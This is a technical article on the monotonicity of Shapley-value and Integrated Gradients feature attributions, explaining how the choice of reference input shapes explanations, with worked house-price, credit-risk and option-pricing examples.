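# Monotonicity of feature attributions as a test of explanations, and the effect of similarity between explicand and reference

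## What is a feature attribution measured against?

Feature attribution is a way to explain a machine-learning model's prediction for one particular case. The model takes in facts about the case, called features, and returns a prediction, such as the price of a house or a loan applicant's credit score. Feature attribution assigns each feature a number that expresses how much that feature contributed to the prediction. Model builders use these numbers to look for mistakes, and fraud analysts see them beside a risk score when they review a payment.

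If a model has learned that larger houses sell for more, readers expect the attribution of floor area to rise with floor area. Researchers call this monotonicity and use it to test explanations. Whether an attribution passes the test depends a good deal on what the house is compared with.

Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, trained a model on house sales in King County, Washington, and used three methods to explain the price it predicted for one house of 1,360 square feet. Two standard methods gave the floor area attributions of −97,000 and −316,000 dollars, and their own method gave it −27,000 dollars.

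These numbers come from different comparisons. The −27,000 dollars comes from a comparison with one home that was 430 square feet larger. The other two figures come from comparisons with averages over many homes, and the explanation doesn't state what floor area those averages represent. Readers can't interpret "The area took 27,000 dollars off the price" until they know which house or collection of houses the comparison uses.

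*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls the input whose prediction needs explaining the *explicand*. The input it is compared with is the *reference*, which much of the literature calls the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes the reference as the answer to the question "Compared to what?"

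Everyday explanations also rely on a comparison. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, cite a social science finding that people explain events by contrast, saying why one thing happened rather than another. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, concluded that people who want an explanation should choose the reference deliberately. To explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, Merrick and Taly would compare it with essays that got an A− rather than with all the essays.

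The choice of reference can determine whether a feature appears to matter. Merrick and Taly explained why a model had rejected a loan application, for which its prediction was 0.28. When they compared the application with all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When they compared it with accepted applications only, the three features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03.

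### Switching features one at a time

Most of these methods use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In model explanation, the features are the players and the prediction is the amount divided among them.

A toy model prices a house at $30 × floor area in square feet × quality grade. The explicand has 2,000 square feet and grade 8, so the model prices it at $480,000. The reference has 1,600 square feet and grade 6, so its price is $288,000. The attributions to area and grade must add up to the difference of $192,000.

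We can start at the reference and switch its features to the explicand's values one by one. Switching the area first gives a house of 2,000 square feet and grade 6, priced at 360,000 dollars, so the area contributes 72,000 dollars. Switching the grade next raises the price to 480,000 dollars, so the grade contributes 120,000 dollars.

If we reverse the order and change the grade first, we get a house of 1,600 square feet and grade 8, at 384,000 dollars. The grade then contributes 96,000 dollars, and the area contributes another 96,000. Area is worth more in a better-built house, so its contribution depends on whether we change it before or after the grade. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

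The Shapley value deals with the problem by averaging over both orders. Area gets (72,000 + 96,000) / 2 = 84,000 dollars and grade gets (120,000 + 96,000) / 2 = 108,000 dollars. The two add up to 192,000 dollars.

For any number of features *n*, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all features, *S* is a set of features that have already switched, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction after those switches. The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* switches too. The fraction is the probability that the features in *S*, and no others, come before *i* in a random order of all the features. With two features, both fractions are one half, so the formula reduces to the calculation above.

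The two houses in the middle of the calculation, large with a low grade and small with a high grade, need not be real. They are *hybrid inputs*, which take some feature values from the explicand and the rest from the reference. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ combinations to evaluate, including the explicand and the reference. Twenty features give more than a million combinations, so in practice software estimates the Shapley value from a sample of them.

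Keep the explicand and the toy model, and change only the reference:

| Reference house | Predicted price of reference | Attribution of area | Attribution of grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 sq ft, grade 6 | 288,000 | +84,000 | +108,000 |
| 2,400 sq ft, grade 7 | 504,000 | −90,000 | +66,000 |
| 2,000 sq ft, grade 6 | 360,000 | 0 | +120,000 |

The area of one and the same house adds 84,000 dollars, takes away 90,000 or does nothing. All three rows are correct.

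The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the proceeds that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, such as that the shares add up to the total and that a player who never changes the result gets nothing. Its defenders often cite this uniqueness. But the theorem applies to a given *v*, and to define *v*, the user must decide what the prediction is when some features are "absent". Sundararajan and Najmi found that different decisions gave such different results that uniqueness was no longer a meaningful argument for any one of them.

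### What stands in for an absent feature

A model for house prices will not usually accept a house with no floor area entered. Something has to fill the gap.

The simplest filler is a fixed value, such as zero or the average of the feature, which needs only one run of the model for each set *S*. For images, a black picture may be a reasonable blank. Tabular data rarely has an equivalent, as Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, and the choice between zero and the mean can change the attributions fundamentally. Zero can also be an unrealistic value, as it is for the floor area of a house.

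One real instance can serve instead. In symbols,

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})$$

where *f* is the model, *x* the explicand, *x′* the reference, and S̄ the features outside *S*. The features in *S* keep the explicand's values and all others take the reference's. The toy calculation used this rule. A fixed value follows the same formula, with an invented *x′* in place of a real one.

The *marginal* approach replaces the single reference with many. It draws the missing values from the whole dataset, regardless of the values that are kept, and averages the predictions. Merrick and Taly proved that the resulting attribution equals the average of the attributions against each reference separately, and Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) state the same equivalence in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. A marginal attribution therefore shows only the average, not the individual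 attributions behind it.

That mean can mislead, because positive and negative attributions can cancel out. If the first two houses in the table get equal weight, the explicand's area has an average attribution of −3,000 dollars and looks irrelevant, although it moved the price by more than 80,000 dollars in each comparison. Merrick and Taly found the same effect in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had a mean attribution of 3 rentals, against 47 for temperature, yet the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

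The pool the references come from also matters. Some methods draw each missing value evenly from the feature's whole range, regardless of how common the values are. When Merrick and Taly tried this on a model of personal income, nearly all the attribution for one low-scoring person went to capital gains. That person had no capital gains, and neither did more than 90% of the people in the data, but the even draw had produced references that mostly did.

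The *conditional* approach preserves the relationship between the features in *S* and the missing ones. If floor area is in *S*, it fills in the missing features from houses with about the same floor area. *v*(*S*) is then the expected prediction given that the features in *S* have the explicand's values. The combinations are more realistic, but a feature's attribution now also reflects what its value implies about the other features.

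Merrick and Taly illustrate the consequence with a model that recommends movers to a removals firm. The model recommends every man and no woman, and ignores lifting ability. In their invented data, 90% of applicants are men, and every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, the conditional approach attributes 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting, while the marginal approach attributes 0.10 to his sex and nothing to his lifting. The conditional approach credits lifting because learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected recommendation from 0.9 to 1. Splitting the attribution this way is bad for anyone auditing the model for discrimination, because the recommendation depends only on sex.

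Something similar probably explains why the marginal method attributes −97,000 dollars to the floor area of the house in King County, while the conditional method attributes −316,000. Small houses tend to be modest in other ways too, and the conditional method can attribute some of the effect of those other features to floor area.

The conditional approach is also hard to apply when features are continuous, because exact matches are rare. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if no other record shares any of the explicand's values, every feature gets the same attribution, regardless of the model. Users therefore have to decide how close a value must be to count as a match, and the attributions depend on that choice.

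There is still a case for the conditional approach. *InstaSHAP* (2025), a paper on fast Shapley explanations, repeats the complaint that fixed-value and marginal methods put too much weight on the algebra of the model and too little on the statistics of the data. Someone who wants to learn about the housing market may prefer the conditional attribution. But a test of whether attributions follow the effect that the model has learned should measure the model's response, which favours the fixed-value and marginal approaches.

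The drawback of those approaches is their hybrid inputs. Combining the floor area of a cottage with the five bathrooms of a mansion produces an *off-manifold input*, which is unlike anything in the training data, so little constrains what the model does with it. The model still returns a price, which enters the average. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that marginal sampling often produces such inputs and that they can distort attributions when features correlate strongly. Using a single real house as the reference does not remove the danger, because most of the houses between it and the house being explained are not real.

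Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also needs a reference but moves all features together. It follows the straight line from reference to explicand and adds up the model's slope along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the toy house, Integrated Gradients gives the same 84,000 and 108,000 dollars as the Shapley value, but in general the two methods differ. For the cube of the sum of two features, with explicand (5, 1) and reference (0, 0), Sundararajan and Najmi report attributions of 180 and 36 from Integrated Gradients and 170 and 46 from the Shapley value. Integrated Gradients also requires a differentiable model, which rules out the tree-based models often used for tabular data.

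### The comparable home

The *pairwise Shapley values* of Xu and colleagues are Shapley attributions measured against one real data instance. They are modelled on comparative market analysis, a method estate agents use to value a house. The agent finds a similar home nearby that sold recently and adjusts its price for differences, such as a smaller floor area or a quieter street, instead of starting from the average of all houses.

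The method has two steps. The first picks the reference, and Xu and colleagues tried three rules for it:

- *Random* selection takes any instance from the background data. It is there mainly as a yardstick for the other rules.
- *Similar* selection takes an instance close to the explicand on a general measure, such as Euclidean distance or cosine similarity (the angle between two lists of numbers). It needs no knowledge of the subject.
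- *Comparable* selection uses criteria from the field. For houses these would typically be the time of sale, location, size and condition.

The second step computes the Shapley value with the single-reference formula. Xu and colleagues did this with KernelSHAP, a widely used program that estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted regression to a sample of hybrid inputs.

They argue that a nearby reference makes off-manifold hybrids less likely, which is plausible, since combining features from two similar houses changes little about either. They also concede that an unusual house may have no similar house to serve as its reference. This could be true of a large share of cases in sparse data or data with very many features.

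Under the formula, swapping the explicand and the reference flips the sign of every attribution. Both directions use the same hybrids, so each step between them keeps its size and weight but changes sign. In the toy case, the 1,600-square-foot house gets −84,000 dollars for its area when explained against the 2,000-square-foot one.

A feature with the same value in both instances, a *matched feature*, gets an attribution of exactly zero, because switching it changes nothing. (Xu and colleagues call this a dummy pair.) It still affects the other attributions. For example, the extra 400 square feet are worth 72,000 dollars if both toy houses have grade 6, and 96,000 if both have grade 8. A program can leave matched features out of the switching, and each one left out halves the number of combinations, although Xu and colleagues did not build this into their program.

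If the explicand and the reference differ in only one feature, that feature receives the whole difference between their predictions, because matching features receive zero and the attributions must add up to that difference.

The method uses an existing formula, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, with a real instance as the reference. Merrick and Taly build up the marginal method from the same single-reference comparison. Sundararajan and Najmi had also suggested matching the reference to the person being explained. For a rejected loan applicant, they would choose a reference of the same age, so that the explanation includes only things the applicant can change. They added that somebody then has to choose the reference and keep it in mind when reading the result. Xu and colleagues contribute rules for choosing the reference and test them on real data.

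They list another advantage that bears directly on monotonicity. Each pairwise attribution comes with a known difference in the feature. For example, 430 square feet less floor area comes with an attribution of −27,000 dollars. Anyone who expects price to rise with floor area can immediately check that the two signs agree. The marginal method's attribution of −97,000 dollars can't be checked this way, because the explanation gives the house's floor area, 1,360 square feet, but not the floor area it is compared with.

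## Why should attributions rise with a feature whose learned effect is positive?

People expect the attribution of floor area to rise with floor area because of a short argument:

1. When floor area goes up and every other feature stays the same, the model's predicted price goes up.
2. The attribution of floor area reports what floor area did to the prediction.
3. A house with more floor area should therefore get at least as high an attribution for it.

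The toy model, which prices a house at $30 × floor area × quality grade, behaves this way. Against a reference of 1,600 square feet and grade 6, the area of a house with 2,000 square feet and grade 8 had an attribution of $84,000. Suppose the owner extends the house to 2,200 square feet and the grade stays at 8. The predicted price rises by $48,000. The attribution of area rises by $42,000, to $126,000, and the attribution of grade rises by the other $6,000, because a good grade is worth more in a larger house. So the argument shows that the attribution of area can't fall when the area increases, but not that it rises by as much as the price.

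Each step of the argument needs some care.

### The effect people expect and the effect the model learned

The claim that the predicted price rises with a feature is about the model, but people who apply the test usually start from a belief about the world. Xu and colleagues write that the direction of a feature's impact "can be hypothesized" even when nobody knows the size of that impact in dollars, and they give bedrooms, the view and traffic noise as examples.

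The number of bedrooms is a harder case. Houses with more bedrooms generally sell for more, but they are also generally bigger. The argument holds floor area fixed, so an extra bedroom means smaller rooms.

Rasmussen and Zuehlke (1988), in *The Evaluation of Residential Living Space*, analysed 138 house sales in Tallahassee, Florida. Their simplest model put the value of an extra bedroom at minus 6% of the price, with floor area held fixed, although the estimate was too imprecise to exclude zero. A second model, in which the value of a bedroom depends on the size of the house, fitted the sales significantly better. For a house with *R* bedrooms and *F* thousand square feet, it values another bedroom at roughly this fraction of the price:

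$$0.54 - 0.36R + 0.33F$$

For a house with three bedrooms, that comes to −14% at 1,200 square feet, +5% at 1,800 and +25% at 2,400. The sign changes at about 1,640 square feet. If a pricing model had learned this formula, it would be a mistake to expect a positive attribution for an extra bedroom in a small house, because the correct attribution would be negative.

Other evidence supports the ordinary expectation that an extra bedroom raises a house's price. Sirmans and Macpherson (2003), in *The Value of Housing Characteristics*, used more than 28,800 sales around Philadelphia and found that each additional bedroom added about 4% to the price, controlling for other features. The large sample makes the estimate precise, but the estimate may still be biased. In the same analysis, a full bathroom added 24% and an extra 1,000 square feet only 3.3%, so the room counts may have absorbed some of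 the value of size.

*Problem of the Week*, an online statistics column, points out that a negative estimate for bedrooms may also be due to chance, because bedrooms and floor area are so closely correlated that the estimate is unstable. That could be true of the Tallahassee estimate, which is based on only 138 sales. The direction of an effect can even differ within one market. In *Sparse-Smooth Spatially Varying Coefficient Quantile Regression* (2025), the effect of the number of rooms fluctuated between submarkets once the model controlled for floor area. Older dwellings were worth less on average, but slightly more in a few outlying areas.

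So before using the number of bedrooms to test an explanation, we need to know how it affects the model's predictions. We can find out without attributions by changing the number of bedrooms in many records, keeping the other features fixed, and seeing whether the predictions rise or fall.

Floor area is a safer choice, since all three of these housing analyses found that it raises the price. But a model is monotone in floor area only if its output never falls when floor area rises, whatever the values of the other features. A random forest, the kind of model that Xu and colleagues trained on house sales, is not guaranteed to meet this condition. Some model builders impose it. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) discusses credit models built so that another overdue payment never lowers the predicted risk of default, partly because it would be unfair if it did.

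### What the attribution reports

With a single reference, the Shapley calculation switches a feature and measures how the prediction changes, so the attribution reflects the feature's effect on the output. The conditional approach can also credit a feature the model ignores, as it did with lifting ability in the removals firm's model.

Sundararajan and Najmi give an extreme case, a model that squares a feature *y* and ignores a second feature, *x*. Nearly all the records have *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 or 2, but one rare record has *x* = 5 and *y* = 5. The model's output for that record is 25, about 22.5 above the average. The conditional approach gives half of the 22.5 to *x*, because *x* = 5 identifies the rare record just as well as *y* = 5 does. On real data, the conditional approach also gave nonzero attributions to the seven of ten features that a model of diabetes progression ignored.

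A conditional attribution can also have the opposite sign to the feature's learned effect. Imagine a city where large houses stand far from the centre, and a model whose predicted price rises with both floor area and closeness to the centre. Learning that a house is large may lower its expected predicted price, because the house is probably far from the centre. Floor area can then get a negative conditional attribution, even though its learned effect is positive. The attribution would reflect where the city's large houses are rather than how the model responds to floor area.

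### Demand monotonicity and sign monotonicity

The argument compares two houses that differ only in floor area and have the same reference, but real houses usually differ in more than that. In the toy model, with a reference of 1,600 square feet and grade 6, a house of 2,100 square feet and grade 4 gets an attribution of 75,000 dollars for its area. The smaller house with grade 8 got 84,000. The larger house gets less because a square foot is worth less in a house with a low grade, so neither the model nor the method is at fault.

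*Demand monotonicity* therefore has a narrow definition. Take a model *f* that is monotone in feature *i*, a reference *x′*, and two explicands *x* and *x\** that are identical except that *x\** has the higher value of feature *i*. A method *A* satisfies demand monotonicity if, in every such case,

$$A_i(x^*, x', f) \ge A_i(x, x', f)$$

*Sign monotonicity* involves only one explicand. For the same kind of model, it requires

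$$A_i(x, x', f) \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } x_i \ge x'_i$$

Chen calls this average individual monotonicity and states it for explicands whose feature values are all at least as high as the reference's. For a feature that lowers the output, such as traffic noise, both inequalities reverse.

Demand monotonicity implies sign monotonicity for any method that gives matched features zero attribution. For example, a house might have more floor area than its reference. In a copy of the house with the reference's floor area and everything else unchanged, floor area is a matched feature, so its attribution is zero. By demand monotonicity, raising the floor area back to its original value can't lower its attribution, so its attribution in the original house is zero or above.

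Single-reference Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give zero attribution to features whose values match the reference. Chen doesn't state this condition in the proof. The proof starts from the reference itself instead of a copy of the explicand with the tested feature set to its reference value, so it covers only explicands that differ from the reference in one feature.

Attributions can have the correct sign without rising with the feature. For example, a method could attribute 50,000 dollars of a house's price to 200 extra square feet, but only 40,000 dollars to 400 extra square feet. Both attributions are correctly positive, but the attribution falls as the area grows. Integrated Gradients can produce attributions like these.

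### "Consistency" compares two models

SHAP, the family of Shapley-based explanations that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, has a property called consistency, which is easy to confuse with demand monotonicity. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, defines consistency by comparing two models on the same input. If adding feature *i* raises the second model's output by at least as much as the first's, whichever other features are already present, then feature *i* must get at least as high an attribution for the second model as for the first.

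In the toy case, if we keep the same house and raise the model's rate for area from 30 dollars to 40, the attribution of area rises from 84,000 to 112,000 dollars. Demand monotonicity applies instead when the house changes and the model stays the same.

Consistency comes from a principle for cooperative games, often called strong monotonicity, in Young (1985), *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*. If a game changes so that a player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, the player's share should not fall. Young proved that only the Shapley value satisfies this principle while also treating interchangeable players alike and dividing all the proceeds. Van Batenburg found a counterexample to Lundberg and Lee's claim that, for model explanations, consistency already implies the equal treatment of interchangeable features.

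Sundararajan and Najmi explain that the Shapley axioms still hold for the conditional approach, but they apply to the value function *v*, which depends on the data as well as the model. A conditional SHAP attribution can therefore be consistent in Lundberg and Lee's sense and still fall as a feature increases, even when the model's output rises with that feature.

### From shared costs to shared predictions

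Demand monotonicity comes from the economics of cost sharing. In the standard set-up, which Moulin and Vohra describe, each party demands some quantity of its own good, and the parties must divide the total cost of meeting these demands. For example, several towns might share the cost of a water system. A town that asks for more water shouldn't receive a smaller bill, or it could save money by ordering water it doesn't need.

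Sundararajan and Najmi apply this to machine learning by treating the model as the cost function, the features as the parties and the attributions as their shares of the cost. The point about incentives doesn't carry over, since features such as floor area don't have incentives, but the idea that a feature shouldn't lose credit for an increase it caused still applies.

*Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995; journal version 1999) studies methods with two basic properties. They are additive, meaning that the shares of two costs added together are the sums of the separate shares, and they charge nothing for a good that never affects the cost. The paper then considers four further conditions, including demand monotonicity and average cost pricing, which requires interchangeable goods to cost the same per unit.

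They proved that no method with the two basic properties can satisfy both demand monotonicity and average cost pricing. When combined with indifference to the units of measurement, demand monotonicity leads to the family of methods that includes the Shapley value, while average cost pricing leads to Aumann-Shapley pricing, the method on which Integrated Gradients is based. The conflict between demand monotonicity and this idea of fair division was therefore known well before anyone used either to explain a model.

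### The capped risk score

Chen raises a similar objection with a small credit model:

$$f(a, b) = \min(0.2a + 0.1b,\ 0.3)$$

Here *a* is the number of payments more than two months overdue, *b* is the number of payments one to two months overdue, and the predicted risk of default can't exceed 0.3. The reference has no overdue payments. An applicant with one of each has a predicted risk of exactly 0.3, with attributions of 0.2 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*.

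If the applicant has two delays of each kind, the risk is still 0.3. Chen observes that a longer delay would add nothing for someone with four shorter delays, who is already at the cap, and concludes that each delayed payment should count equally, which gives each kind 0.15. The attribution of the longer delays then drops from 0.2 to 0.15 although their number has doubled, which Chen takes to violate demand monotonicity.

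It doesn't, because both features have changed. An applicant with two longer delays and two shorter ones should be compared with an applicant who has one longer delay and two shorter ones. The second applicant is also at the cap, and equal shares per payment would give the longer delay 0.1, so adding another longer delay raises that feature's attribution from 0.1 to 0.15.

The example works if the features can take fractional values and *a* rises from 1 to 1.5 while *b* stays at 1. Equal shares per unit then give *a* an attribution of 0.3 × 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.18, down from 0.2, and this time only *a* has changed. Together with Friedman and Moulin's result, this shows that the conflict is real, even though Chen's numbers don't produce it.

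Equal shares may not be fair, because they ignore the difference between longer and shorter delays. Two longer delays would reach the cap on their own, while two shorter ones would reach only 0.2. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both give 0.2 to the longer delays and 0.1 to the shorter ones. That seems the better answer for an applicant who wants to know which late payments counted most against them.

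Chen proposes settling for sign monotonicity in some cases and, where the effect of an increase matters, using the applicant's own earlier record as the reference. If the applicant has missed another payment since last month, sign monotonicity ensures that the attribution for it won't be negative. This works well for following one person over time, but it is less useful to a bank that explains thousands of applications against one shared reference. The bank's staff will compare attributions across applicants, and they will draw the wrong conclusion if two applicants differ only in their payment records and the worse record gets the smaller attribution, so demand monotonicity is worth having in this case. When each explicand has its own reference, as with pairwise Shapley values, sign monotonicity is the more natural requirement.

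### Trust from easy cases

For most predictions, nobody knows the correct attributions, so an explanation can't be checked against them. Chen and Guo (2026) argue in *Shapley in Context* that if a method gives sensible results in simple cases, where people have clear expectations, they have more reason to trust it in cases where they have no such expectations.

Chen and Guo tried this with FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. A sentence about "strong" earnings scored 0.94, and the same sentence with "stable" scored 0.87. Against a neutral reference sentence, "strong" received an attribution of 0.95 and "stable" 0.57, which is the expected order.

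The attributions of the two adjectives differ by 0.38, although the two scores differ by only 0.07. The word "earnings" offsets most of that difference, since its attribution rose from 0.05 to 0.34 when "stable" replaced "strong". Chen and Guo explain this as an interaction, because "stable" is vague until the reader knows what is stable. Still, anyone who looked only at the adjectives would greatly overestimate the effect of changing the word. Demand monotonicity doesn't rule this out, because it constrains the order of attributions but not their size.

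The example also assumes that the model scores "strong" at least as high as "stable" in every context, as Chen and Guo's condition requires. They base this assumption on the usual meaning of the words, but "strong headwinds" would be worse news than "stable headwinds".

If the model is monotone, an attribution with the wrong sign is a serious failure. A negative attribution for extra floor area misdescribes a model that never lowers the price for it. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that an explanation is right, because a program can pass without ever running the model. Suppose a program reported the difference in each feature between the explicand and the reference as its attribution, so that 400 extra square feet always got 400. Its attributions would always rise with floor area, have the right sign, and be zero for matched features.

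Sundararajan and Najmi list demand monotonicity as one of seven desirable properties. This program would fail two of the others, which require that features the model ignores get zero attribution and that the attributions add up to the difference between the two predictions.

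## Which attribution methods are guaranteed to be monotone?

The Shapley value with a fixed reference satisfies demand monotonicity, the requirement that raising a feature with a positive learned effect never lowers its attribution. Chen writes out the short proof, which Sundararajan and Najmi skip as easy.

Take the toy house of 2,000 square feet and grade 8 again, with the reference of 1,600 square feet and grade 6, and extend it to 2,200 square feet. The Shapley value of area is the average of two steps:

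| Step | Before the extension | After the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Switch area while grade is 6 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| Switch area while grade is 8 | 96,000 | 144,000 |
| Average | 84,000 | 126,000 |

Each step starts from a house with the reference's 1,600 square feet, so the extension doesn't change the starting price. It only adds floor area to the house at the end of the step, which can't lower the price in a monotone model. The price change in each step therefore increases or stays the same, and so does the average of the two.

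With more features there are more steps, but the argument is the same. If *x\** is the explicand *x* with a higher value of feature *i*, then

$$A_i(x^*) - A_i(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S \,\bigl[f(x^*_i, x_S, x'_{\text{rest}}) - f(x_i, x_S, x'_{\text{rest}})\bigr]$$

where *w*ₛ is the weight from the Shapley formula and "rest" stands for the features that still have the reference's values. Each bracket compares two inputs that differ only in feature *i*, so no bracket is negative. The weights are positive, so the sum isn't negative either.

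Sign monotonicity holds as well: if the explicand has more floor area than the reference, no switch of area can lower the price.

The proof uses the model's predictions only at the hybrid inputs. *Explaining Risks* (2025), a paper on financial models, states the sign property this way: if adding feature *i* never lowers *v*, the Shapley value of *i* is not negative. Floor area's Shapley value will therefore have the right sign even for a random forest that isn't monotone everywhere, as long as the extra area never lowers the predicted price at any hybrid of the two houses. With 20 features, this condition covers 524,288 pairs of hybrids that differ only in floor area.

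The guarantee also assumes exact Shapley values. The sampling error of KernelSHAP and similar programs can give a small attribution the wrong sign.

Finally, the reference has to stay the same. Suppose a program picks a new comparable home with 2,400 square feet and grade 7 after the extension. The attribution of area then drops from 84,000 dollars to −45,000 dollars, because the extended house is smaller than its new reference. Both attributions have the right sign, but demand monotonicity doesn't apply because they use different references.

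### When several features rise together

Demand monotonicity covers a change in one feature. Suppose a model multiplies loan size by the number of late payments, counting at most two, and the reference is zero for every feature. An applicant with a loan of size 1, one late card payment and one late mortgage payment gets a prediction of 2. The Shapley value attributes 0.5 to each kind of late payment and 1 to loan size.

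If the applicant has two late payments of each kind, the prediction is still 2, but each kind now gets 0.33 and the loan gets 1.33. The loan's share rises because either kind of late payment is now enough to reach the cap, while the loan is still necessary. The counts of both kinds of late payment have increased and their attributions have fallen, although the model is monotone.

Moulin and Sprumont (2003) propose a condition for cost sharing, called group monotonicity, that would rule this out. It requires that if several parties raise their demands, they do not all pay less. Neither the cost-sharing version of the Shapley value nor the method behind Integrated Gradients satisfies it. This matters for real data, where features such as floor area and the number of bathrooms usually rise together.

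### Averages over many references

The marginal attribution is the average of the attributions against single references. If none of these attributions falls when the house gets larger, their average doesn't fall either. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that demand monotonicity therefore carries over to the marginal approach, as long as the references and their weights stay the same.

The sign is harder to interpret. With two equally weighted references, one with 1,600 square feet and grade 6 and the other with 2,400 square feet and grade 7, the average floor area is 2,000 square feet. A house with 2,010 square feet and grade 8 is slightly larger than average, but its area gets an attribution of −825 dollars. This is the average of +86,100 dollars from the comparison with the smaller reference and −87,750 dollars from the comparison with the larger one. The negative amount is larger because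 a square foot is worth more in the better-built reference.

The attribution of area changes sign at about 2,014 square feet for a grade-8 house and about 2,019 for a grade-4 house. A negative marginal attribution means that the feature's value lowered the prediction on average across the comparisons, which isn't the same as the value being below average. The sign is certain only when the feature's value is at least as high as in every reference, or no higher than in any reference.

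### The uniqueness theorem

Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the single-reference Shapley value is the only attribution method that satisfies these six conditions, along with some minor technical ones:

- *Efficiency*: the attributions add up to the difference between the predictions for the explicand and the reference.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
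- *Dummy*: a feature that the model ignores gets zero.
- *Affine scale invariance*: changing a feature's unit or zero point, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions unchanged.
- *Symmetry*: if the model treats two features interchangeably, and the features have equal values in the explicand and equal values in the reference, they get equal attributions.
- *Demand monotonicity*.

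Their statement of the result for machine learning leaves out efficiency, but the theorem does not hold without it, because a method that doubled every Shapley value would satisfy the other five conditions.

The proof reduces model explanation to cost sharing. It first shifts and flips the features so that the reference is zero and the explicand has no negative values, which affine scale invariance allows. A model's output can fall as a feature rises, but costs in a cost-sharing problem never fall. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore add a linear function steep enough to make the output rise everywhere, then subtract the same function. Linearity lets them attribute the increasing sum and the linear function separately. Both are ordinary cost-sharing problems, for which Friedman and Moulin had already shown that only one method meets the conditions.

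Other methods can satisfy demand monotonicity if they give up another property. Always switching floor area before grade satisfies it, since the proof works for any order, but breaks symmetry. Friedman and Moulin also describe *serial cost sharing*, which satisfies demand monotonicity but depends on the units of measurement.

If we replace demand monotonicity with *proportionality*, only Integrated Gradients remains. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the reference is zero and the model depends only on the sum of its features. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) confirm in *Why Groups Matter* that Integrated Gradients satisfies the other five conditions on the list.

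### Integrated Gradients follows a path that moves

Chen takes a counterexample from Friedman and Moulin:

$$f(a, b) = \frac{ab}{a + b}$$

This is also the formula for the resistance of two resistors in parallel. The output rises with both features. With a reference of (0, 0) and *b* fixed at 1, the two methods give these attributions:

| *a* | Output | Integrated Gradients: *a* | Integrated Gradients: *b* | Shapley: *a* | Shapley: *b* |
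|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Raising *a* from 1 to 3 raises the output, but the Integrated Gradients attribution of *a* falls.

This happens because the straight line from the reference to the explicand changes direction when *a* changes. On the line to (1, 1), the two features are always equal, and the slope with respect to *a* is 1/4. On the line to (3, 1), *a* is always three times as large as *b*, and the slope is 1/16. The attribution to *a* is its change from the reference times the slope, so it falls from 1 × 1/4 = 1/4 to 3 × 1/16 = 3/16.

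The Shapley value avoids this because its steps for *a* run parallel to the *a* axis. When *a* rises, each step stays in place and gets longer.

Integrated Gradients still satisfies sign monotonicity. A monotone model's slope with respect to each feature is never negative on any line from the reference to the explicand, so a feature that is higher in the explicand than in the reference can't get a negative attribution.

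Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods on another monotone function, the smaller of two features, with explicand (5, 1) and reference (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the second feature. The Shapley attributions are 0.5 each, because the function is zero until both features have switched from their reference values to their explicand values. Sundararajan and Najmi incorrectly report them as 2.5 and −1.5, and the −1.5 would violate sign monotonicity.

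Chen and Gao (2024), in *Attribution Methods in Asset Pricing*, prove that Integrated Gradients satisfies demand monotonicity for models in which the feature's effect is positive and doesn't shrink as the feature rises. An example is the effect of a share's price on the value of a call option, the right to buy the share at a set price.

One of their counterexamples is a bond that makes a single payment at the end of its term. Its value falls as the interest rate rises, so the attribution of the interest rate should become more negative. For a 30-year bond that pays 100 dollars, raising the rate from 6% to 12% lowers the value from 16.5 dollars to 2.7. With a reference of zero for the payment and the interest rate, their formula gives the rate an attribution of −29.8 dollars at 6% and −24.3 at 12%, which is less negative. The Shapley value gives −41.7 and −48.6 dollars, which becomes more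 negative as required.

Chen and Gao also found a violation in a neural network they trained on 2008 prices of US stock index options. The violation occurred for a put option, the right to sell at a set price, when the index was close to that price.

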